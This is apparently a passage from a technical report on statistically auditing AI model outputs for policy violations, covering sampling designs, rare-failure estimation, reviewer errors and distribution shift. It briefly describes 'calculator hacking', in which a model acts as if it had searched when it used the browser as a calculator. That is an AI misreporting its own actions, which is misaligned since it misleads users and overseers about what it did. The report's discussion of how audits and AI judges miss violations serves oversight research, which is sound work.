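In the earlier comparison, the sharper judge rated 15,000 outputs as almost certainly clean, and Neyman allocation gave them 22 of the 300 reviews. Suppose the judge is wrong about one kind of violation, perhaps in a language it handles poorly, and 100 such violations are among the 15,000. The pool then has about 259 violations, or 1.3%, and the right verdict is block. But there is an 86% chance that the 22 reviews miss all 100, and the estimate would then usually be near 0.8%, with no sign of a problem. If the reviewers do find one, it counts as about 680 violations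 and adds 3.4 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased because the rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates, but an auditor who runs the audit once will probably get an underestimate.

Mixing in uniform sampling also helps here. If half of the draws are uniform, the 15,000 outputs get about 124 reviews, and the chance of missing every hidden violation falls to 44%. Each violation found among these outputs counts as about 120 in the estimate, so a single one no longer dominates it. SOLD's labelling floor limits the weights for a similar reason. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), a study of safety guarantees for control systems, also finds that the certified bound on the failure rate depends on the largest weight the method allows.

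Adaptive selection can make the problem worse because it uses the failures already found to choose what to sample next. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested this on a mathematical example with three separate failure regions. An adaptive method that sampled too narrowly missed the third region and gave a biased estimate, while one that sampled more widely had a better chance of finding it. An auditor who keeps reviewing outputs that resemble known violations could miss a new kind in the same way.

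### Finding failures and measuring their rate

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, uses one surrogate model both to find failures and to estimate how common they are. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score for each input and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It learns from other models' results on the same or similar inputs.

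Estimating the average failure rate and finding failures require different selection rules. To estimate the rate, *ProEval* picks the input whose result would most reduce the uncertainty about it. To find failures, it keeps only the inputs that the surrogate predicts are likely enough to fail, then picks the one whose prediction is most uncertain.

The estimation rule needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to get within 1 percentage point of the true rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On ToxicChat, a data set of real user conversations with human safety labels, the version that learned from other models' scores had an error of 0.2 points with 1% of the data labelled, compared with 6.4 for random sampling. On DICES, another safety data set, the error fell only from 10.0 to 6.7 points.

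Huang and colleagues tested the failure-finding rule on two sets of reasoning questions, with 100 picks per run.

| | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among random picks | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Failures among targeted picks | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| Picks to the first failure, random | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| Picks to the first failure, targeted | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Treating the 48% as the model's failure rate would overstate that rate almost threefold. Weighting cannot correct the figure, because the rule always selects the top-ranked input and the others have no chance of being chosen.

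The estimation rule also selects inputs without randomness, so its accuracy depends on how well the surrogate predicts the inputs nobody checked. The proof that its estimate is unbiased assumes the new model's results follow the same statistical pattern as those of earlier models. When Huang and colleagues deliberately used unsuitable earlier models, the error grew as much as 100-fold. Auditors have to consider that a new model may violate the policy in ways its predecessors did not. Even an error of 1 point would equal the entire limit in the running example.

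*ProEval* can also have a language model write new questions that resemble likely failures. Developers can fix violations found this way before release. But the new outputs are not part of the pool, so they do not count towards its violation rate. They could decide the verdict only under a policy that forbids even one violation of that kind.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A pool usually contains one reply per prompt, while a model in use may answer the same prompt thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

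Estimating such small probabilities directly takes too many samples, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. They also mix in some of the original model's word choices so that any reply the original could give remains possible. The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

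Those 500 replies are for a single request, and an automated judge labelled them. An auditor with 300 human reviews could not check even one request this way. Even a good estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19% when another model paraphrased the request.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model produces a rare fault. The method uses two versions of the model, from before and after training that makes the fault rarer. ALE reverses the effect of that training, continuing past the earlier version until the fault is common enough to measure. From one batch of 1,024 labelled outputs, it estimates the fault's rate and how quickly that rate changes with the amount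 of reversal, then extrapolates back to the model with no reversal. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates as low as a few in 100,000.

Importance sampling on the same batches was sometimes much worse. On one coding task, its estimate was 1.3% of the directly measured failure rate, because the altered model had written none of the faulty programs that the real model wrote. The 95% interval ran from about 0.8% to 2% of the direct rate, so the sample gave no sign of an error. On another task, a single heavily weighted failure made the estimate 11 times too high. ALE's estimates in these two cases were within a factor of 1.5 of the direct rate, but on the same two tasks they were off by factors of about five and eight for versions of the model from other stages of training.

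These tests covered short pieces of code from one small model, and a program checked them for faults. Like the method of Angell and colleagues, ALE needs access that an outside auditor may not have. It requires the word probabilities of both versions.

### Limits that no review budget can certify

Halving the limit doubles the number of clean reviews needed for a release. The table uses Kaur's figures for a 95% bound and assumes two minutes per review.

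| Limit | Clean reviews needed | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 10,000 hours |

A single violation or reviewer false alarm would raise these numbers. The running example's pool is too small for the last two rows. Even if reviewers read all 20,000 outputs and found no violations, the rule of three would bound the model's own violation rate only at about 0.015%.

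At such limits, a clean sample barely changes what the auditor believes. Suppose the limit is 0.01% and the auditor considers rates of 0.02% and 0.005% equally likely. After 300 clean reviews, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 49%. If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong block, the auditor should still block, and the verdict depends almost entirely on the prior belief. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that this dependence is a reason to state the prior openly and use all available information. It warns that 95% upper bounds, which are meant to be cautious, can backfire when used in a decision calculation.

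Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and say what other evidence they rely on. One option is a skilled attempt to make the model fail. Suppose such a testing campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would for telling a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring them is hard. Testers need to check that the campaign would expose a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur found that laboratories almost never report the result of such a check. A hundred prompts within one campaign count as one trial, because each depends on the replies before it.

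An auditor could forecast the worst risk in a large release from a smaller number of test queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful reply and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The auditor would have to assume that the trend continues and that real queries resemble the tested ones.

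When harm requires several steps, the auditor can test each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that fails all 40 tests of a dangerous four-step task, ten for each step. They ask how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make while the auditor remains 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The auditor cannot tell from the test results which case applies, or whether the agent would do better in real use than in the prepared tests.

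For conventional software, a proof can replace some of the sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof rules out failure on all but one input in a million, the remaining inputs can fail up to one time in 1,000 without exceeding that overall rate, and certifying this takes about 3,000 runs on them without a failure. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that free text never breaks a content policy. But a developer may be able to prove that software around the model blocks certain actions, such as sending a payment without approval, and the auditor could then use the human reviews for outputs that the proof does not cover.

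## Reviewers who make mistakes

The calculations so far have assumed that the reviewer's labels are correct, and SCALE's guarantee also depends on this. With a 1% limit, safe outputs outnumber violations by about a hundred to one, so if reviewers wrongly report a few of every hundred safe outputs, those reports can outnumber the real violations.

The usual replacement describes a reviewer by two probabilities. The detection rate d is the share of violations that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate a is the share of safe outputs that the reviewer wrongly reports. In a pool with a violation rate of θ, violations add dθ to the rate of reports and safe outputs add a(1 − θ). The reported rate is therefore

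dθ + a(1 − θ) = a + (d − a)θ.

If d is greater than a, the reported rate rises with the true rate. The true rate is then above the limit L exactly when the reported rate is above

corrected limit = a + (d − a) × L.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of violations and wrongly reports 2% of safe outputs. For a model at the 1% limit, the expected reported rate is 2% + 0.88 × 1%, or 2.88%, so that becomes the limit for reported violations. In the running example, 300 random reviews would produce about eight reports, six of them false alarms. An auditor who compared this reported rate of 2.7% with the original 1% limit would block the model. The earlier rule of releasing after 299 clean reviews would also fail, because even a model that never broke the policy would pass only 0.2% of the time.

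Using 2.88% as the limit removes the bias, but reviewers' mistakes still add noise. At a true rate of 0.5%, the reported rate is 2.44%, and each label has almost five times the variance of a perfect one. For an estimate of 0.5% to lie 1.645 standard errors below the limit, the usual one-sided 5% standard, the auditor needs about 3,300 reviews, six times the 540 needed with perfect labels, even when both error rates are known exactly. The increase is smaller for a test that can stop early and limits both kinds of wrong verdict to 5%. The minimum average number of reviews for that test rises from 1,700 to about 7,300, a little over four times as many.

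False alarms account for nearly all of the extra reviews. By the same 1.645 standard, a reviewer who missed 10% of violations but never raised a false alarm would need only 11% more reviews than a perfect one. A reviewer who caught every violation but wrongly reported 2% of safe outputs would need five times as many as a perfect one.

False alarms also cancel most of the benefit of choosing outputs well. About 92% of the reports on outputs that the judge passed would be false alarms, so labels from that group become much noisier. Neyman allocation would then assign 18 of the 300 reviews to flagged outputs instead of 52. Its standard error would be 1.00 percentage points, against 1.06 for uniform sampling, compared with 0.31 and 0.51 when labels were perfect.

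### When the error rates are only estimates

*Noisy but Valid* uses the corrected limit to test a model with an imperfect judge. People label a small random sample, which gives estimates of the judge's detection and false-alarm rates. The judge then labels a much larger sample, and the auditor releases the model if the judge's rate of flags is far enough below the corrected limit c. For a 5% chance of a wrong release, the required margin is

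1.645 × √( c(1 − c)/n + L²d(1 − d)/n₁ + (1 − L)²a(1 − a)/n₀ ),

where n is the number of outputs the judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of violations and safe outputs in the human sample. Grading more outputs shrinks only the first term. The other two make the test stricter when the human sample is small.

The researchers tried this in simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, on two collections of online comments, and on the replies from Alpaca 7B. Wrong releases stayed at about 5%. The test approved acceptable models more often than one that used the human labels alone when the judge was good, and less often when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered methods usually did better than this test, but a version of it given the judge's true error rates did best, because it didn't have to estimate them.

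The guarantee is approximate and, according to the paper, may become less accurate when failures are rare. In the running example, the judge catches about 75% of violations and flags 1.4% of safe outputs, which fails the paper's condition for using a judge this way. Even a judge that caught every violation would have to flag fewer than about 0.8% of safe outputs to beat direct human review.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply the same correction to human reviewers. The reviewers' error rates have to come from outputs with adjudicated labels, which a more careful process has settled. With m₁ adjudicated violations and m₀ adjudicated safe outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

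(1/(d − a)²) × [variance of the reported rate + θ²d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/m₀].

More reviews reduce only the variance of the reported rate. If the auditor measured the 2% false-alarm rate on 300 adjudicated safe outputs, the standard error could not fall below 0.91 percentage points, however many other outputs people reviewed. To show that a model with a true rate of 0.5% is within a 1% limit, the auditor would need at least 2,700 adjudicated safe outputs in addition to the reviews.

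The factor in front also grows quickly when reviewers or judges can barely distinguish the two kinds of output. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in image benchmarks, corrected the findings of AI judges whose detection rate was only 6 percentage points above their false-alarm rate. The resulting estimate of the share of wrong labels was 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%.

Sometimes no number of reviews can settle the verdict. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 2%, but the auditor knows only that it lies between 1.5% and 2.5%. To be sure a release is right, the auditor must assume the lowest value, which gives a corrected limit of 2.385%. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has a reported rate of 2.44%, so it can never pass. If the range were 1% to 3%, the corrected limit for a release would be 1.89%, and even a model with no violations could not pass. Choi and colleagues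 note more generally that when nothing is known about reviewers' reliability, one label per output does not determine the violation rate.

A cautious auditor should therefore use the lowest plausible detection and false-alarm rates when justifying a release, and the highest plausible rates when justifying a block. Most of the effort should go into estimating the false-alarm rate, because at a 1% limit, an error of one percentage point in that rate moves the corrected limit by 0.99 points, while the same error in the detection rate moves it by 0.01 points.

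### How selection changes the errors

The correction assumes that the error rates apply to the outputs under review, but reviewers find some outputs harder than others. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged whether each sampled item broke a stated rule. Their individual answers matched the data set's label 81.6% of the time overall but 72.6% on model responses.

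Selection rules that favour uncertain outputs may send reviewers the ones they are most likely to get wrong. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated this with simple classifiers, three public data sets and up to 120 labels. With correct labels, requesting the most uncertain cases beat random choice on all three data sets. Uy then corrupted some labels, either at random or more often near the boundary between the classes. On one data set, errors concentrated near the boundary shrank this advantage by about one percentage point more than random errors did, at six of eight error rates. On the other two, there was no clear difference between the two kinds of error. Once Uy matched the share of wrong labels in the two conditions, errors concentrated near the boundary did no detectable extra harm.

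Uy's experiment used artificial errors and aimed to train a classifier, so it is weak evidence of how often safety reviewers make mistakes. It does suggest that the error rate among the selected outputs is worth tracking. An auditor who estimates a violation rate must also weight those errors correctly. Suppose reviewers wrongly report 20% of the safe outputs that the judge flagged and 1.7% of the other safe outputs, an average of 2% over the pool. In the Neyman sample of 52 flagged and 248 passed outputs, they would wrongly report about 4.1% of the safe outputs. If the auditor used that figure without weighting it, the corrected limit would be 4.9%, and a pool would reach it only if its true violation rate were about 3.3%.

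Correcting a result with average error rates can make it less accurate, even when the averages are right. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined how well AI labellers measure patterns in online conversations, including how toxicity changes with depth in a thread. Correcting the measured depth pattern with average error rates made it less accurate in 47% of 113 combinations of labeller and data, and the median bias rose from 53% to 62% of the true pattern. An overall violation rate is a simpler target, but an auditor who compares languages or kinds of harm would face the same difficulty.

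Reviewers may also make different mistakes when they can see the judge's score. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this kind of anchoring by showing 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The effect on safety reviewers could be larger or smaller, but it would do most damage among outputs the judge passed, where an audit for release is weakest. If seeing a pass lowered the detection rate among those outputs from 90% to 50%, 144 violations would produce as many reports as the auditor expects from 80. Including the 120 flagged violations, the pool's violation rate would be 1.3%, but it would appear to be at the limit.

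Hiding the AI judge's verdict from reviewers is an easy precaution against anchoring. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, hid both the verdict and which model had produced each transcript when they checked three AI judges of coding agents. Where reviewers must see the machine's answer, Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes recording how often they correct a machine error, accept one, change a correct answer or pass an unclear case to someone else. The count of accepted errors would expose anchoring, provided that somebody later establishes the right answer.

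Reviewers may also miss more bad outputs when bad outputs are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If safety reviewers behaved the same way, an auditor who measured their detection rate on a balanced sample would use 93% when the real rate was 70%. With a 2% false-alarm rate, the audit would then estimate a true rate of 1.34% as 1%, which is the limit.

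When violations are rare, people can also start to count more things as violations. David Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that people began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and that judgments of whether research proposals were ethical shifted in a similar way. In a safety audit, that shift would raise the false-alarm rate, which has far more influence on the corrected limit.

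Selection changes how often reviewers see violations. About 5% of outputs in the Neyman sample are violations, compared with 0.8% of the pool, so a detection rate measured on random outputs may not apply to that sample. The auditor can instead measure it by mixing adjudicated outputs into the reviewers' normal queue, unmarked and in random order. Adding many violations would measure the detection rate faster but would also make violations more common, so the measured rate could be too high for the ordinary queue.

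### Second readings, adjudication or new outputs

An auditor who doubts the labels can pay for more labels on the same outputs or for labels on new ones. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is best when the aim is to find the better of two classifiers and the budget is large enough. A majority vote among three people raises the expected difference between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5, whereas tripling the number of items has the same effect as raising it by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. A search of nearly five billion settings found no exception at smaller budgets. The theorem can fail if unlabelled items are expensive or if the labelling errors favour the worse classifier.

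Reviewer mistakes affect a release audit differently from a comparison of two classifiers, because an audit measures one model against a fixed limit. In a comparison, a label matters only when the classifiers disagree on an item, and a wrong label then credits the wrong classifier without increasing the spread of the scores. In an audit, every safe output that a reviewer wrongly flags adds noise, and nearly all the outputs in the pool are safe.

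The table compares the value of four ways to allocate 300 readings, using the Beta(1, 99) belief and the costs from the running example. The reviewers catch 90% of violations and wrongly report 2% of safe outputs as violations, and their errors are independent.

| Use of 300 readings | Outputs read | Corrected limit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading each | 300 | 2.88% | 0.02 |
| Three readings each, majority vote | 100 | 1.09% | 0 |
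| Second reading of each reported violation, counted only if both agree | about 291 | 0.85% | 0.16 |
| Adjudication of each reported violation by someone who is always right | about 291 | 0.90% | 0.19 |

With perfect labels, 300 reviews were worth 0.20. Single readings by these reviewers lose about nine tenths of that value. Rereading only the reported violations recovers most of it and takes about nine extra readings. This is efficient because false alarms cause most of the noise, and every false alarm is a reported violation. Reading each output three times is worth nothing here because 300 readings then cover only 100 outputs, too few to change the verdict even if all are clean. At much larger budgets, three readings per output would beat one.

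The result depends heavily on reviewers making their errors independently. Suppose half of the false alarms come from outputs that every reviewer would report. A second reading then leaves about 1% of safe outputs wrongly reported, and the value falls from 0.16 to less than 0.04. Dorner and Hardt note the extreme case, in which everyone gets the same items right and wrong, so a majority vote gains nothing. An adjudicator helps in such cases only if they know something the first reviewers did not, such as how the policy's owner interprets it.

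Some safety evaluations already check selected labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measures how easily people can provoke forbidden replies, had reviewers read 84 responses again because the automated evaluator and the first human label disagreed. The second reviewers saw neither verdict, and they overturned 18 of the first labels, or 21%. First readings therefore need checking, but rechecking only disagreements makes the evaluator look more accurate than it is. Every changed label then agrees with the evaluator, while mistakes that the evaluator and the first reviewer shared remain in the data.

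### Mistakes and disagreements about the policy

A label can be wrong only if the policy gives a right answer. In one of Lim and Neo's checks, the reviewer and the judge disagreed on three of ten transcripts in which a user had only asked questions. The agent had edited comments or documentation, and the reviewer considered these edits too minor to count. The written rule covered any file edit, so the judge was right by that rule. A second reviewer with the same intuition would have given the same answer as the first.

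In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) studied 6,760 cases in which a moderation model disagreed with human labels on Reddit. They used an AI model to assess the moderation model's decisions, and it classed 80.6% as defensible under the written rules. The exact share deserves some caution because an AI made the assessment and both researchers work for Reddit. They also had the AI assess 37,286 decisions under both more and less detailed versions of the rules. The added detail reduced the share of ambiguous decisions by 10.8 percentage points, so clearer rules can remove some disagreements that adding reviewers would not.

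Safety researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts reached a kappa of 0.692 on 270 model responses. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, report 0.67 among annotators of responses in South Asian languages, with a senior reviewer settling the final labels. Agreement can also vary within a study. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether assistants notice safety rules about timing. Kappa between a person and the recorded labels was 0.53 on one set of cases, but 0.33 on 30 control cases designed to contain no violation.

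An auditor cannot put these figures directly into the corrected limit, because kappa depends on how common violations are. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of safe outputs would have a kappa of 0.78 on a sample in which half the outputs violate, but 0.27 on a pool with a 1% violation rate, even though their raw agreement would rise from 89% to 96%. Kappa also does not distinguish mistakes from different readings of the policy. If the experts' 0.692 had come from a balanced sample and reflected only independent mistakes, equally common on safe and unsafe outputs, each expert would be wrong about 8% of the time. At that rate, showing that a model with a 0.5% violation rate is below a 1% limit would take more than 20 times as many reviews as with perfect labels. Everyday outputs are probably easier to judge than those in safety benchmarks, but an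 auditor would still have to demonstrate the example's 2% false-alarm rate.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that rating criteria can allow several valid interpretations, while the usual procedure combines people's ratings into a single reference label. In an audit, those interpretations could put the violation rate on opposite sides of the limit. If a strict reading of the rule on medical advice gives a rate of 1.3% and a lenient one gives 0.6%, more reviews will measure both rates more precisely but won't settle which reading to use. Whoever owns the policy has to choose, preferably before seeing which verdict each reading produces.

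If an organisation instead wants to measure the range of opinion, many readings per output make sense. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the smallest budget for a reliable comparison almost always involved more than ten raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item on the DICES safety data rose from 40 to 100 for one measure when the analysis followed each rater's habits across items. With 300 readings, even ten per output would cover only 30 outputs, far too few to test a 1% limit.

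### When a review is worth its cost

If the purpose of a review is to correct one decision, the condition is fairly simple. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, send a case to a person when

r × C > c + (1 − q) × C′,

where r is the probability that the automatic decision is wrong, C the cost of that error, c the cost of the review, q the reviewer's accuracy, and C′ the expected cost of a reviewer's mistake. Before counting any costs, reviewing a group of cases improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine on those cases. Yu and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. The formula put the break-even accuracy at 93.05%, and in a simulation with reviewers of varying accuracy the benefit appeared between 90% and 95%.

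By this rule, the example's reviewer should correct only flagged outputs. About 30% of the judge's flags are correct, while the reviewer would label about 96% of the flagged outputs correctly. On passed outputs, the judge is right 99.8% of the time and the reviewer only 98%, so replacing the judge's labels with the reviewer's would add errors.

A verdict needs a different condition, because a release depends on evidence about the outputs the judge passed. The judge gives all of them the same label, so even a less accurate reviewer adds information about how many violations the judge missed. The reviews are worth buying when they reduce the expected decision loss, calculated with the reviewers' real error rates, by more than their total cost. If a wrong block costs $100,000, the 300 readings in the table are worth about $6 each when every output gets one reading, and about $54 each when a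 second person checks the reported violations. At $10 a reading, only the audit with second readings would pay for itself.

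## When use differs from the audited sample

Even if reviewers labelled all 20,000 outputs correctly, the auditor would know only the violation rate of the pool. The verdict concerns the outputs that users will receive. Let q(x) be the share of request x among all requests in use, and r(x) the chance that the model's reply to it violates the policy. The rate in use is then

θ_use = sum of q(x) × r(x) over all requests.

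Distribution shift can mean a change in any part of this formula. When new users arrive or existing users find new purposes, the mix of requests changes, and q(x) no longer equals p(x), the request's share of the pool. When the developer alters the model's instructions or connects it to new tools, its answers to the same request change, which changes r(x). A revised policy also changes r(x), even if every reply stays the same.

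### What reweighting can repair

Of these, reweighting can correct only a change in the mix. The auditor multiplies each label by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is how many times as common the request is in use as in the pool. Suppose flagged outputs make up 4% of use but 2% of the pool. Their ratio is 2, the ratio for passed outputs is 0.98, and the rate in use is 4% × 30% + 96% × 0.2%, or 1.39%, which is well above the limit even though the pool is within it. The auditor can detect this without new human reviews by running the judge on real traffic and counting the flags.

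If the auditor knows the new mix in advance, the best way to divide the reviews also changes. Neyman allocation for the new mix assigns 90 of the 300 reviews to flagged outputs, compared with 52 for the old mix.

Reweighting requires known ratios and overlap, meaning that every kind of request found in use has some chance of appearing in the pool. It can't provide evidence about a new kind of request that no one has reviewed. The violation rate within each group must also be the same in use as in the pool. If flagged outputs violate 30% of the time in the pool but 40% of the time in use, the corrected figure is still wrong.

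Estimating the ratios is much harder than using known ones. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), which studies certificates of a model's error rate under a changed mix, reports that the version with estimated weights needs far more samples than the version with true weights. On the paper's only real data set, the method never issued a certificate.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two problems on software that sorts users' requests and answers only when its confidence is high enough. The target was for at least 90% of its answers to be right. When requests outside its competence rose to 30% of the total, this precision fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting raised it to 93.5%, but the software then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the right answers changed while the requests stayed the same, the density ratios were all 1, so reweighting had no effect. After a 5%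 change of this sort, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the precision but about halved the number of requests answered, and after a 10% change the recalibrated software answered none.

When the policy changes, reviewers have to reread some of the outputs they already labelled. If the new rule is narrower, it can only change labels from violation to safe, so reviewers need to reread only the violations they found. If it is broader, they must reread the outputs they labelled safe, which make up nearly the whole sample.

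### A robust limit

Before release, the auditor may be unable to estimate the ratios but willing to bound them. Suppose use can make any output at most G times as common as in the pool. Each output i then has a weight wᵢ between 0 and G, and the weights average 1. The rate in use is

θ_use = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N) / N ≤ G × θ,

because each violation counts at most G times. Use reaches this bound if every violation becomes G times as common and safe outputs become rarer to make room. With G = 2, an audited rate of 0.8% may be 1.6% in use. To release under a 1% limit, the auditor therefore needs an audited rate below 0.5%. For the running example, the robust limit is 100 violations instead of 200. The pool has about 159, so the right verdict changes from release to block.

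The next table shows how many random reviews, all clean, a release then takes.

| Largest factor G | Robust limit | Test with a 5% error limit | Beta(1, 99) belief, costs 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 | 140 |
| 1.5 | 0.67% | 448 | 260 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 598 | 380 |
| 2.5 | 0.4% | 748 | 500 |

Under the Beta(1, 99) belief, 300 random reviews are worth 0.20 when use matches the pool. At a factor of 2 they are worth nothing, because the auditor would block even after 300 clean reviews. The reviews have value only when the factor is below about 1.67.

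Under the original limit, more than 200 of the 400 flagged outputs had to be violations for them alone to put the pool over. Now more than 100 is enough. An auditor who reviews 300 of them will estimate about 120 violations in the group, with a standard error of about five. Reviewing only flagged outputs can therefore practically settle a block, though it could never justify a release. This evidence won't change the decision of an auditor who would block anyway, but it is useful to one who must also limit wrong blocks and to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

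The auditor may do better to work on narrowing the factor. The 1.6% bound assumes that every violation, and nothing else, could become twice as common in use. If only the proportions of flagged and passed outputs can change, doubling the flagged share gives 1.39%, and the violation rate stays within 1% as long as flagged outputs make up no more than about 2.7% of use. The judge can measure that share on live traffic from the first day.

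Multiplying the audited risk by a finite factor cannot cover requests that the pool lacks entirely. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) covers them with an additive bound. It adds to the audited risk the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probability of any set of outcomes in the pool and its probability in use. This standard is demanding when violations are rare. An audited rate of 0.8% leaves only 0.2 percentage points below a 1% limit, and a new kind of request that always produced violations would use up that margin if it made up 0.2% of use.

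### How far use moves from a simulated deployment

Williams and colleagues provide some of the best evidence about this factor. They simulated deployments by having a candidate model continue users' earlier conversations, then compared the forecast rates of misbehaviour with those observed after release. When the rate of any kind of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For forbidden content alone, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on OpenAI's sets of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

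The forecast rates were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average, or 2.44 when the researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Some errors were much larger. If these averages were treated as bounds, the robust limits would be 0.57% and 0.41%, so a model would have to be noticeably safer for an outside auditor without access to recent traffic to reach the same verdict.

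The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment, which removed any change in the mix of requests. Most of the error remained, because the model answered the same requests differently in the simulation. Neither reweighting nor a bound on the mix would have accounted for this. They concluded that with a perfect simulation of the production system, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A factor of 2 for the mix is therefore not excessively cautious.

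Better engineering can partly close the gap between audits and real use. In a later test on coding tasks, a language model simulated the responses of the tools that the agent called. When the simulator had only basic information, another model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original code, the earlier tool responses and read-only access to other services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

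A forecast that repeated the previous model's rate did about as well overall as the simulation, which was better in 11 of 20 categories. For a small update, the predecessor's measured rate in use may be as good a guide as a new pool. The simulation can also miss rare dangers. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

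### Whether targeted reviews are more fragile

In the running example, whether a shift hurts verdict-driven selection more than uniform review depends on where use moves. It could hurt more because verdict-driven selection concentrates labels where the old pool made the verdict uncertain.

If the flagged share doubles to 4% in use, the auditor can reweight the labels already collected. The standard error of the rate in use is 0.37 percentage points with a targeted sample of 52 flagged and 248 passed outputs, compared with 0.79 for a uniform sample of about six flagged and 294 passed. The targeted sample does better because use has shifted towards flagged outputs, which it covered most heavily.

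The opposite happens when use shifts towards outputs that the judge wrongly rates as safe. The sharper judge from earlier rates 15,000 outputs as almost certainly clean. Suppose 400 of these are in a language it handles poorly, and 20 of the 400 violate. The pool's rate is then 0.9%, still within the limit. If the language becomes five times as common in use, the rate rises to about 1.2%. If reviewers found one of the 20, the auditor would at least know that the judge's scores are wrong.

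The obvious reply to the objection is to reserve part of the review budget for outputs chosen uniformly at random. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of doing this.

| Plan for 300 reviews | Reviews of the 15,000 | Chance of finding any of the 20 | Standard error if the judge is right (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman allocation | 22 | 3% | 0.19 |
| One quarter random | 73 | 9% | 0.20 |
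| Half random | 124 | 15% | 0.23 |
| All random | 225 | 26% | 0.45 |

The objection therefore holds for Neyman allocation with an overconfident judge, but it applies less to the selection rule that makes betting evidence grow fastest. That rule's labelling floor sends about 46% of draws to the 15,000 outputs, which gives a 17% chance of finding a hidden violation. Uniform review is also a weak safeguard, because it misses all 20 hidden violations about three-quarters of the time.

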